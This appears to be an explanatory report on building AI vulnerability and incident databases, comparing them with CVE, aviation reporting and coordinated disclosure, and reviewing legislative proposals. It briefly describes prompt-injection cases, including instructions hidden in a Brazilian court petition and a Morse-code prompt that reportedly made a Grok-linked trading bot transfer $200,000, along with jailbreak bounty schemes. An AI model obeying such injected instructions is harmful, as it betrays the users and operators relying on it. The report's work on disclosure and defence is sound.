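# An open global database of AI vulnerabilities, and independent researchers' access to models, data and compute

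## What an AI vulnerability is, and how software vulnerabilities are recorded

An AI vulnerability database is a shared record of the ways artificial intelligence systems fail. It lets people who build, use or study these systems learn of a failure without rediscovering it. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has served this purpose in software security since 1999. It is an international list that gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in the CVE records and adds severity scores and other details. The CVE list held about 327,000 records in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

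No system for AI has comparable standing. Some developers take reports about their own models, and a few other organisations collect reports about any developer's models, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the groups who receive reports rarely pass them on. Proposals to close that gap differ over who should see a report and when, and they also depend on who can find failures. A developer's staff can inspect a model's internals and training data, while a university researcher can often do little more than send questions to the public version, and may breach the terms of service by sending too many.

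### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

Five terms recur in this debate. The examples below imagine a pharmacy that puts a chatbot on its website.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm | The chatbot sometimes gives the adult dose when a parent asks about a small child |
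| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident | The chatbot answers questions about doses and no pharmacist checks the answers |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that someone could exploit | A customer can word a request so that the chatbot shows another customer's prescriptions |
| Incident | A real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy breach | A parent follows the wrong dose and the child falls ill |
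| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A parent reads the wrong dose, notices a different one on the bottle and follows the bottle |

"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. It includes failures that need no attacker, some of which are serious. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* gives bad mental health advice as an example of harm that AI systems already cause. Flaws, hazards and vulnerabilities are conditions, whereas incidents and near misses are events, so one flaw may cause many incidents or none. CVE lists conditions, so it can include a vulnerability that no one has exploited yet.

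The distinctions between these terms are less sharp than a table suggests. The pharmacy's chatbot arguably broke the pharmacy's policy as soon as it gave the wrong dose, so on a strict reading the near miss was already an incident. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in identical words and distinguish them only by profession, with safety engineers using the first term and security specialists the second.

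The AI definition of "flaw" is adapted from the definition of a vulnerability used by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find vulnerabilities and vendors deal with each other. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The AI definition keeps almost the same wording but widens "security policy" to include safety and other undesirable effects.

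The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability more narrowly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system keeps running). The pharmacy chatbot's leak of prescriptions could meet that definition, but its wrong doses would not, because they occur without anyone exploiting a weakness.

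An older version of the CVE rules, which Microsoft still reproduces in its *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, defined a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)". The current rules drop that phrase and bar the organisations that issue CVE numbers from basing a decision solely on the product being AI. Whether a model's misbehaviour can meet the rest of the definition is disputed.

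### Flaws in AI and bugs that AI finds

People use "AI vulnerability" for two unrelated things, and much of the news of 2026 concerns ordinary software bugs that somebody found with an AI tool. One example is Copy Fail, a bug dating from 2017 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* (2026), Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found it with the firm's AI-driven code analyser. The bug itself doesn't involve AI, and its CVE record could have been the same if Lee had found it by reading the code.

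Bug-finding of this sort has grown quickly. Infosecurity Magazine reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had allegedly discovered thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The managers of CVE have responded with a trial scheme, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, for AI companies that discover vulnerabilities too quickly and in too great a number for the existing processes to handle. The scheme covers bugs that these companies find in other people's software, not failures of AI models.

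The software around a model falls between the two. Programs that load model files have had bugs that let a doctored file run malicious code on the user's machine. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* treats these as normal software vulnerabilities, whose CVE numbers belong to the loading program. Few people would dispute this. The contested cases are those in which the program works as written but the trained model still does something it should not.

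### The life of one software bug

The React2Shell bug went from private report to NVD entry in four days. The steps came in a typical order, but much faster than for most bugs. React, a widely used library for building websites, has a feature that lets a page in a visitor's browser call a function on the website's server. The browser sends a request, and React unpacks it into data and runs the function. Lachlan Davidson, the security researcher who found and named the bug, discovered that React did this unpacking unsafely. An attacker with no account on the site could send a crafted request and make the server run the attacker's own code.

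Davidson reported the bug on 29 November 2025 through Meta's bug bounty, a standing offer to reward outsiders who report bugs. Davidson was not required to do anything more, and responsibility passed to the vendor. According to the timeline in React (2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed the bug the next day and started on a fix with the React team. By 1 December they had a fix, and the React team was testing it with hosting companies and other projects that build on React. Some hosts added temporary protections while the bug was still secret. On 3 December the team released the fix and announced the bug as CVE-2025-55182. They told users which versions to install but withheld further technical detail until the fix had spread.

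The number came from a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation allowed to assign CVE identifiers and publish the records. For React2Shell, that was again Meta. NIST's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), the bug's page in the NVD, lists "Facebook, Inc." as the source of the record, which arrived on the day of publication. Vendors often number their own bugs. From 1999 to 2016, only MITRE, the American non-profit that runs CVE, issued numbers, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Services Workshop* (2022). The program then let more organisations issue them, and by the end of March 2026 it had 502 numbering authorities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds the program.

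The CVE Program's rules address the risk that a vendor could keep an embarrassing bug off the list by declining to number it. The authority whose remit fits best, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number, which the rules call a right of first refusal. If the bug is already public and that authority refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must judge the case itself. If it finds a vulnerability, it must direct another authority to assign the number. If the vendor is not a numbering authority and will not ask for a number, the finder can request one directly from MITRE.

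An authority can reserve a CVE number while the bug is still secret. A CVE record can be reserved, published or rejected, according to We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags*, and a published record can also carry a tag that marks it as disputed. Once an authority has made a numbered bug public, it has 72 hours to publish the record. The record must name at least one product and give the type or cause of the vulnerability, but it can be published before there is a fix.

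Two problems count as separate vulnerabilities, and should get separate numbers, if engineers can fix them independently. Products that share the same faulty code share one number, so Next.js, a popular framework that builds on React, appears in the NVD under React's number.

The NVD, which belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes last. NIST analysts examined the React record on 5 December, two days after it arrived. They added a code for the class of weakness and a long list of the exact product versions at risk. A company's scanning software can compare that list with the software the company runs. On the same day, CISA added the bug to its separate list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. It gave government agencies until 26 December to act, then on 9 December moved the deadline forward to 12 December.

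The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates a bug's severity from 0 to 10, based on a short set of questions about the bug. The Linux kernel project gave Copy Fail a 7.8, according to a post on the oss-sec (2026) mailing list. The attack is simple, needs no action from a victim and does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the attacker must already have some access to the machine, which lowers the score. React2Shell, which an attacker can exploit over the internet without an account, has the maximum score of 10.0. The questions don't cover harm to a person who follows bad medical advice from an AI model.

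The React team published its severity score of 10.0 before NIST had analysed the record. NIST used to add its own score to every record, but since April 2026 it no longer does so routinely when the numbering authority has supplied one (NIST, 2026). As a result, the only severity score for many bugs comes from the company that wrote the faulty code. NIST also now adds other details promptly only to records that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026), which include bugs on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026).

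NIST notes that MITRE and the numbering authorities do not help patch the vulnerabilities on the list. The vendor writes the fix, and the owner of each website has to install it.

### Why finders tell the vendor first

Davidson told Meta, and published only when a fix was ready. Security practitioners call this coordinated disclosure, a practice that grew out of a long dispute. The finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay.

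CERT/CC began work in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, had disabled a large part of the early internet. People who found vulnerabilities could report them to CERT/CC in confidence, but many of them came to suspect that vendors were slow to act because they had no deadline. From 1993, they could instead publish all the details immediately on the mailing list Bugtraq. This put pressure on vendors and warned administrators, but it also helped attackers. A compromise spread in the following years, in which reports stayed private for a fixed period and were then published. CERT/CC announced in 2000 that it would normally publish 45 days after a report, with or without a patch, and Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014.

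Delaying publication gives the vendor time to write a fix. The finder gets credit and a date after which they can publish, and users learn of the bug when they can fix it. React2Shell gives some idea of how much the delay matters. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) reports that a working public demonstration of the attack was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement. If Davidson had posted his finding on 29 November, attackers could have had several days to exploit the bug before a patch existed. This was an extremely serious bug in very common software, and a less serious one would draw less attention. Even with the delay, anyone who had not updated within about 30 hours was exposed.

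Coordinated disclosure is customary, but a vulnerability can be entered in CVE without it. The CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy, though it lists the usual elements, including an attempt to notify the vendor, an embargo while the vendor works on a fix, and an agreed publication date.

In the Linux project, separate groups of volunteers fix security bugs and assign CVE numbers, and the two groups do not confer, according to a mailing-list exchange hosted by Openwall (2026). A bug usually gets its number about a month after the fix is in a public release, unless somebody asks for it sooner. After Copy Fail, contributors to the oss-sec mailing list argued over whether people who find bugs should also give early warning to the companies and groups that package Linux for users. Researchers at the security firm Qualys had said they would deal only with the kernel's security team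 in future.

When a vendor stalls, the finder can bring in a coordinator, a neutral body that contacts the affected parties and manages the timing. Infosec Institute's *How to reserve a CVE* advises approaching CERT/CC if a vendor is slow or resists patching. According to its *What is CVE?*, CERT/CC can also issue CVE numbers, though generally only for bugs it coordinates.

AI makes the coordinator's job harder because many flaws are transferable, meaning that a flaw in one model also affects models from other developers. Longpre and Appel observe that researchers who find such a flaw often report it to only one company or to nobody.

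### Who does the finding

Davidson could find React2Shell because React's code is public, and Meta's staff could examine it as part of their job. Few outsiders can see as much of a leading AI model, so a tester's relationship to the developer matters more in AI than it did with React2Shell. Longpre and Appel sort evaluators into three degrees of independence.

A developer's own testers (first party) usually have the deepest access, but their employer decides what becomes public. Contracted evaluators (second party) work for outside organisations under an agreement with the developer. The agreement may give them access that the public lacks, but it may also limit what they can publish. This group includes embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer under such an agreement. Independent researchers (third party) have no contract with the developer. They can choose their own questions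 and publish findings that embarrass a developer, but they normally have only a customer's access, and a developer's terms of service may forbid the methods they need, such as reverse engineering or automated collection of a model's answers.

The categories overlap. A researcher who collects a bounty has been paid by the developer but is not its contractor, and an academic with free credits from a laboratory has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

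### Four views

People who accept this background still disagree about what to build for AI. Supporters of open publication want a public database to which anyone can contribute, so that users, journalists and rival developers learn of a flaw at the same time as the developer responsible. Supporters of coordinated disclosure also want flaws published, but only after the affected developers have had time to respond. Longpre and Appel propose a central office that would send each report to every company concerned and later publish it. Others favour confidential exchange, in which companies and governments share what they find among themselves and the public may never see the details.

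Finally, NVIDIA questions the whole analogy with software. It gives the example of a vision model that reads a subtly altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. The model has applied its parameters exactly as training set them, and every model of its kind can be tricked in the same way. NVIDIA therefore argues that there is no discrete defect to assign an identifier to, and that the problem should be fixed in the application around the model.

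## The case for an open database to which anyone can contribute

Supporters of an open database argue that AI developers repeat each other's mistakes because they have no shared record of past ones. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, founded the AI Incident Database to provide one. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), he wrote that intelligent systems cause harm "without a collective memory of their failings" and imagined how people would use the database. In one example, the risk officer of a social network that is about to launch automatic translation searches for "translate" and finds that a user was arrested after their post of "good morning" was translated as "attack them". In another, an engineer designing a self-driving car finds that a woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side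 of a bus, and adds such pictures to the car's safety tests.

McGregor also expects a record to change arguments inside companies. Someone worried about a launch could send colleagues a link to a real case, and he writes that it then becomes impossible to "proceed in ignorance of harms".

Buyers and regulators need evidence that the seller doesn't control. Castro's *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities* compares an AI database with the records US agencies keep on medical devices and car defects, which show how products perform in use. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that the government typically learns of AI failures from the media. In the same article, McGregor argues that careful companies should also want good public statistics, because without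 them people will blame every company for the harm the least responsible one causes.

The reason for letting anyone contribute is that developers can't foresee every use of their products. McGregor writes that even well-intentioned ones "fail to imagine what can go wrong", and recent entries in his database lend this claim some support. Somebody reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. In Florida, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a couple's missing puppy to ask them for a vet's fee. A developer's own testers probably wouldn't have thought of either.

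Supporters also hope to see patterns that no single case reveals. McGregor complained in 2020 that nobody could say whether AI incidents in policing were becoming more common. Journalists now use his database for such questions. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, used it to report that the number of reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

Trends like this are hard to interpret. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Daniel Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, warns readers not to treat clusters of incidents as measures of how often harm occurs. He had found AI-generated videos about Kosovo's election and then worked backwards through the local press, so the next batch contained many incidents from Kosovo. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation with its own monitor of AI incidents, notes that incidents have attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share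 of all AI news. A rising count could therefore reflect more harm, more use of AI, more journalism or more work by the database's editors. An open database is probably better for showing that the same kind of failure has occurred in several products than for measuring how quickly failures are becoming more common.

### The comparison with aviation

McGregor's two models were CVE and aviation. In aviation, an accident involves death or substantial damage, and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns them, it is an accident. An aviation "incident" is close to what this report calls a near miss. Investigators examine both the machinery and the people involved, and their findings go into a shared, searchable database.

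McGregor credits much of aviation's growing safety to this practice, citing a calculation that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. That figure reflects everything that changed in aviation over fifty years, so it doesn't measure how much the records contributed. But they plausibly helped, because a finding from one crash can change a part, a checklist or a training course for every aircraft of the same type.

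AI lacks several of the conditions that help people learn from aviation accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board has a legal duty to investigate civil aviation accidents, and its staff can usually examine wreckage and flight recorders. No agency has a comparable duty for AI failures in general. The best evidence is often a log that the developer holds, and a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners, so investigators know who must make a change. In AI, thousands of companies build products on other companies' models, and a customer may not know which model a product uses.

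McGregor also acknowledges that aircraft all do much the same job, whereas people can apply AI to anything. An AI database therefore has to accommodate failures that its designers didn't anticipate. He told Bloomberg Government that the government knows how safe flying is "on a per mile basis", but the open AI databases don't count how much people use each system, so they can't provide an equivalent rate.

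The analogy with aviation also does not clearly support openness. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) attributes the success of aviation reporting to a "blameless safety culture", in which people report failures because they trust that the purpose is to prevent a repeat. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that they report promptly. Aviation relies on both this confidential system and a public record of accidents. The AI Incident Database, which puts companies' names in its headlines, is much more like the public record.

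A good record of an accident does not guarantee that people will prevent another. Incident 3 in McGregor's database is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The second happened less than five months after the first, even though investigators had already started work.

### The AI Incident Database

McGregor began the project in late 2018. A few people already kept their own lists of AI failures in Google Docs or on GitHub, and several of them donated their lists to the first version, according to Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*. Technology companies fund Partnership on AI, which sponsored the database, and share its board with non-profit groups. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor co-founded for the purpose, now runs the database.

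Anyone can submit a link to a public report of a failure, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. An editor then decides whether the report qualifies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Uber's self-driving cars running red lights counted as a near harm. If the harm has not happened yet, or nobody has detected it, editors file the report as an "issue", which is close to a hazard.

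If other reports already describe the same event, the editor adds the new report to the existing incident number. Otherwise the incident gets a new number, and its submitter gets the credit. A public leaderboard ranks the top submitters. McGregor wanted several reports for each incident because people often disagree about what happened. The 737 MAX entry had 18 in 2020. At first he left incidents untitled because he doubted that companies and campaigners would agree on the wording. Incidents now have titles, most of which contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly".

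Editors have to decide what counts as one event. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, and the editors could have treated this as one incident or as one for each family. Chatbots make the problem worse because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people when millions use the product. The editors' solution is to class an incident as a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harm and the same systems as one already in the database.

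Outside groups can add their own classifications to the database. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts incidents by type of harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers technical causes. Because news reports seldom give technical details, it lets people mark a cause as known or only likely. In 2024, 188 of the database's just over 750 incidents had this second classification, so an engineer looking for something to fix could find an analysis of the cause for about a quarter of them.

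The collection has since roughly doubled. In September 2026, the newest incident on the home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697, though the numbers are not an exact count. Atherton counted 108 incidents added in the three months to January 2026 and 148 between May and July, many of which had happened earlier. In the spring, Atherton searched news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed.

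The May to July batch gives an idea of what the database now contains:

| Atherton's grouping | New incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images made without consent | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
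| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Scams and political influence make up more than a third of the batch. In most of these cases, somebody used an image, voice or video generator and got what they asked for. The entries may help a bank or an election official, but a developer can learn little from them about which flaw to fix. Other entries are closer to what McGregor's imagined engineer needs, such as the one about a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away.

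McGregor's assessment after eight years was partly gloomy. He concedes that companies and governments have not collected and shared incident data as he had hoped. He blames companies' reluctance on the law, because lawyers suing a company can demand its internal documents, and an honest account of how a product hurt someone could become evidence against the company. He notes that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits awaiting the result. Governments face a political obstacle, because data on harm raises the liabilities of powerful companies in a way that data on security bugs does not.

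He now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He advises governments to start with security incidents. Both suggestions are practical, but the first gives outsiders no new evidence, so a company might stop repeating its own mistakes without its competitors learning from them.

The database's independence also has limits. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) asks companies that sell AI safety and compliance services for sponsorship, and offers them early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". These firms have a commercial interest in how their customers see AI risk, although they are not the developers whose failures the database records.

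### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is closer to CVE, because it records weaknesses in systems rather than harmful events. A US non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, runs it. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* includes unintentional failures such as demographic bias in its definition of a vulnerability, so many of AVID's "vulnerabilities" would be flaws in this report's terms. AVID aims to give enough detail about the model and data for others to reproduce a failure, which news articles rarely do.

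AVID has two kinds of record. A vulnerability describes a failure that recurs, and a report gives one concrete example with evidence. The pharmacy chatbot's leak of prescriptions would be a vulnerability, and one test that produced a leak would be a report. AVID's *Database* sorts reports into four types by strength of evidence:

- An issue rests on one example or a handful, judged qualitatively.
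- An advisory draws on several incidents, also judged qualitatively.
- A measurement has data and a numerical metric.
- A detection is a measurement that passes a set threshold or a statistical test.

AVID had 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports at launch, according to *Introducing AVID v0.1* by Subho Majumdar, a machine-learning scientist and AVID's founder. Majumdar invited anyone to add more, through an online form or by proposing a change to the database's files on GitHub. More than three years later, AVID rebuilt the database around general-purpose AI and the software built with it, and added 277 reports at once. It has paused adding vulnerabilities because the field has not agreed on what counts as one.

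Many of those 277 reports copy existing records or give the results of automated tests, rather than describing new discoveries by members of the public. The first 58 on the 2026 list copy CVE records, largely for ordinary bugs in AI software. The next 66 describe jailbreaks (wordings that get a model past its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker slips into text the model reads). Then a long run of reports covers a single model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each gives the result of one test by garak, a program that automatically sends a model hostile prompts. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* also attributes some crowdsourced failures to the security firms Wiz and Mindgard and to The Browser Company.

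Automation explains much of the growth. AVID's software can fetch an NVD entry by its CVE number, or convert the output of garak and of Inspect AI, a tool for safety evaluations, into AVID reports. An AI agent can also draft a report from a web page. Majumdar says almost all early contributors struggled with the long form, so this should help people who have found a failure but don't have time to document it. Automation also makes it easy to add records that contain nothing new. Copying a CVE record into AVID makes it convenient to view alongside other AI failures, but the security community already had that record.

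AVID used to classify every record under its own scheme. It now offers a library of classification schemes, so a security team can use severity scores while a policy team sorts the same records by regulatory category.

Occasional overlaps between the two databases illustrate the supporters' argument. AVID lists a prompt injection against several OpenAI models under the name "Morse Code Businessman", with a report date of 19 February 2026. The AI Incident Database records that on 4 May an X user reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot linked to Grok, another company's model, transfer $200,000 in tokens. A developer who saw the earlier report would have had a reason to test Morse code, although the two prompts may have worked differently and the bot's builders may have had no chance to see the report.

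### Other collections

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is the database most similar to the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that both rely mainly on news and trade media, accept public submissions and have editors review them. AIAAIC's scope is wider and includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

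The OECD monitor is much larger, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards. It gathers news articles automatically, and AI writes the explanation of why an event counts as an OECD incident or hazard. It can therefore cover more events than human editors could, but each case gets less scrutiny.

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods people use to attack AI systems, with case studies. Defenders can use it to learn how an attack works. Unlike AVID, it does not set out to cover failures that occur without an attacker.

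A German company has tried to merge these efforts. Its site, ai-incidents.eu, opened with 25,824 records from seven collections, including the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and ATLAS. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* cautions that several records may describe the same event. The site also labels whether information came from a vendor, an affected person or an independent investigation, which would matter to a buyer who does not want to rely on the vendor's account.

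### Proposals for national databases

Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that private databases lack the money and support to reach the necessary scale. He proposed that Congress put NIST's AI Safety Institute in charge of two national databases. The first would cover incidents that caused tangible harm, and would draw on records that agencies already keep. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, would note when AI had made a product unsafe. The second, either an extension of CVE and the NVD or a separate system, would list vulnerabilities in foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

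Congress has moved slowly on such ideas. In 2024, a U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, proposed that NIST update the NVD to include AI vulnerabilities and study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed. The bill's last recorded action was a committee stage on 25 September 2024 (CongressDocket, 2024), and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

Three representatives introduced the U.S. House's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June 2026. The summary in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary NIST programme to collect reports of vulnerabilities and other flaws, and support for a national database. A more cautious substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated two days after the bill, directs NIST to "seek to convene stakeholders to consider"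 a voluntary process, which NIST could do without opening a database.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a separate package of AI bills, some of which cleared the same committee in July, had not reached the House floor by 17 September. In the Senate, Mark Warner has introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which also aims to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

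Some proposals would require reports without making them public. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would give developers of the most capable models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department. The Future Society's plan would require companies to report deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but let them choose whether to report near misses.

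Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that a sweeping mandate would burden companies and collect information of little use. He would restrict reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replies that taking part would help a company in court by showing that it had learned from other companies' failures and acted reasonably. That defence works only if the company acted on what it learned. A company that reported a problem and left it unfixed would have documented its own negligence, and McGregor's account suggests that corporate lawyers plan for this case.

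### What people have done with the records

The clearest use of such a database so far is in research and teaching. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), researchers downloaded all 874 incidents then in the AI Incident Database to check whether the worries of downstream developers, who build products on existing models, matched real failures. In a classroom study, *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023), students each chose an incident and worked out who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards.

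McGregor says that the OECD based its common framework for reporting AI incidents partly on the database's work, and that this framework prompted the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to begin their own. The OECD has also influenced the database, since Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards".

Evidence that a record changed a product is harder to find. The risk officer and the engineer in the 2020 paper are hypothetical examples. The database had over 400,000 active users in 2025, and in November alone it sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 complete downloads, but McGregor himself wonders how many of the visitors were AI agents. Traffic also doesn't show whether readers changed anything as a result. A design requirement or safety test that cited an incident number would be much better evidence, but companies usually keep both private.

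## The case for telling developers first through a common reporting system

A public record of a flaw does not necessarily reach the people who can fix it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, pointed out that neither the AI Incident Database nor AVID had a procedure for coordinating disclosure with developers or for including their side. Supporters of coordinated disclosure think the main thing missing is a way to send one report to every affected developer before the flaw becomes public.

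### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, a version of software's coordinated disclosure for machine-learning models. Their main difficulty was that everybody expects a model to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to the developer, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more useful. Finders and developers therefore need a standard for deciding which mistakes count as flaws.

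The proposed standard is the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. In an extended card, the developer would state the system's intent, with numerical targets where possible, and its scope, including known problems that the developer doesn't expect to fix within a year. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope. For example, if the developer of an image generator promises in the card that its pictures will be free of demographic bias, and nearly all its pictures of surgeons show men, that is a flaw. Without that promise, the same result might not count as one.

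This standard lets developers avoid reports by promising little. Cattell and colleagues noted that the card for a Mistral model that other companies were meant to build on was too sparse for their process. They suggested that a purpose should come into scope once enough people use the model for it, whatever the card says, but they didn't say how many would be enough. Ghosh has since worked with others on a broader definition that also counts breaches of implied policies.

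A finder first sends the developer sample inputs and the outputs they produced. The developer checks whether the samples show what the finder claims, and then whether the behaviour breaches the card. It can reject the report if the samples are unrepresentative. For example, a finder might submit 20 pictures of surgeons, all men, and the developer might reply that the finder picked them out of hundreds. The finder can then appeal to an independent panel, which may ask the developer for a fuller sample and examine it in confidence. If the report succeeds, the system keeps the samples and retests them periodically, because the problem may return in a later version of the model.

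Organisers tried structured outside testing at DEF CON, a hacking conference, in 2024. Hundreds of testers received detailed model cards and wrote reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues conclude that such testing is feasible at scale. It probably is, but the event was set up for this purpose, so it doesn't show that a company would accept a panel's ruling against a product it was selling.

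### When one flaw affects several developers

In Cattell and colleagues' example of good practice, researchers at Google found an attack on ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. They had only one company to tell. A flaw that transfers to other companies' models is harder to disclose, because the finder has to work out which models it affects, find the right address at each company, fill in a different form for each and decide when to publish. Telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

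Contracts can also make it harder to warn other developers. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety research programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they examined the programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that help people make weapons of mass destruction. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, and it is unclear whether they may tell a second developer whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 explicitly lets finders tell other companies.

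In 2025, 34 authors proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. As Longpre and Appel describe it, someone who finds a flaw would send one report to the Center, which would forward it to the model's developer, suppliers of training data, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set a publication date and handle requests for more time. The Center would be useful because companies often build a model into a product without telling the public, so the person who finds a flaw can't know everyone who needs to be told about it.

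*Building Trust* (2024) proposes that the finder and the model's provider first analyse a safety problem together. Once they had established that it was a real hazard, a central body would give it a "Common Flaws and Exposures" number, similar to a CVE number. People could use the number to refer to the same flaw in different products, which forwarding a report doesn't make possible.

Longpre and Appel also want finders to use a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it breaches. For bad outputs, the report should also include how often they appear. Otherwise, a developer who tries a prompt once and gets a normal answer might dismiss a flaw that appears in one conversation in 20.

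Under the 2025 proposal, developers would also protect good-faith researchers from legal action and pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security bugs. OpenAI has since partly done the latter. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* describes a public programme for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for some of them. Researchers must also be able to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time, so a flaw that appears in one conversation in 20 would not qualify, even if millions of people use the product.

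### A survey of twelve reporting forms

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of the most prominent reporting forms and schemes before designing their own, FLARE-AI. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had some route to publication and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

| Reporting form | Systems covered | Fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing | Route to publication |
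|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bug bounty) | Google's | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
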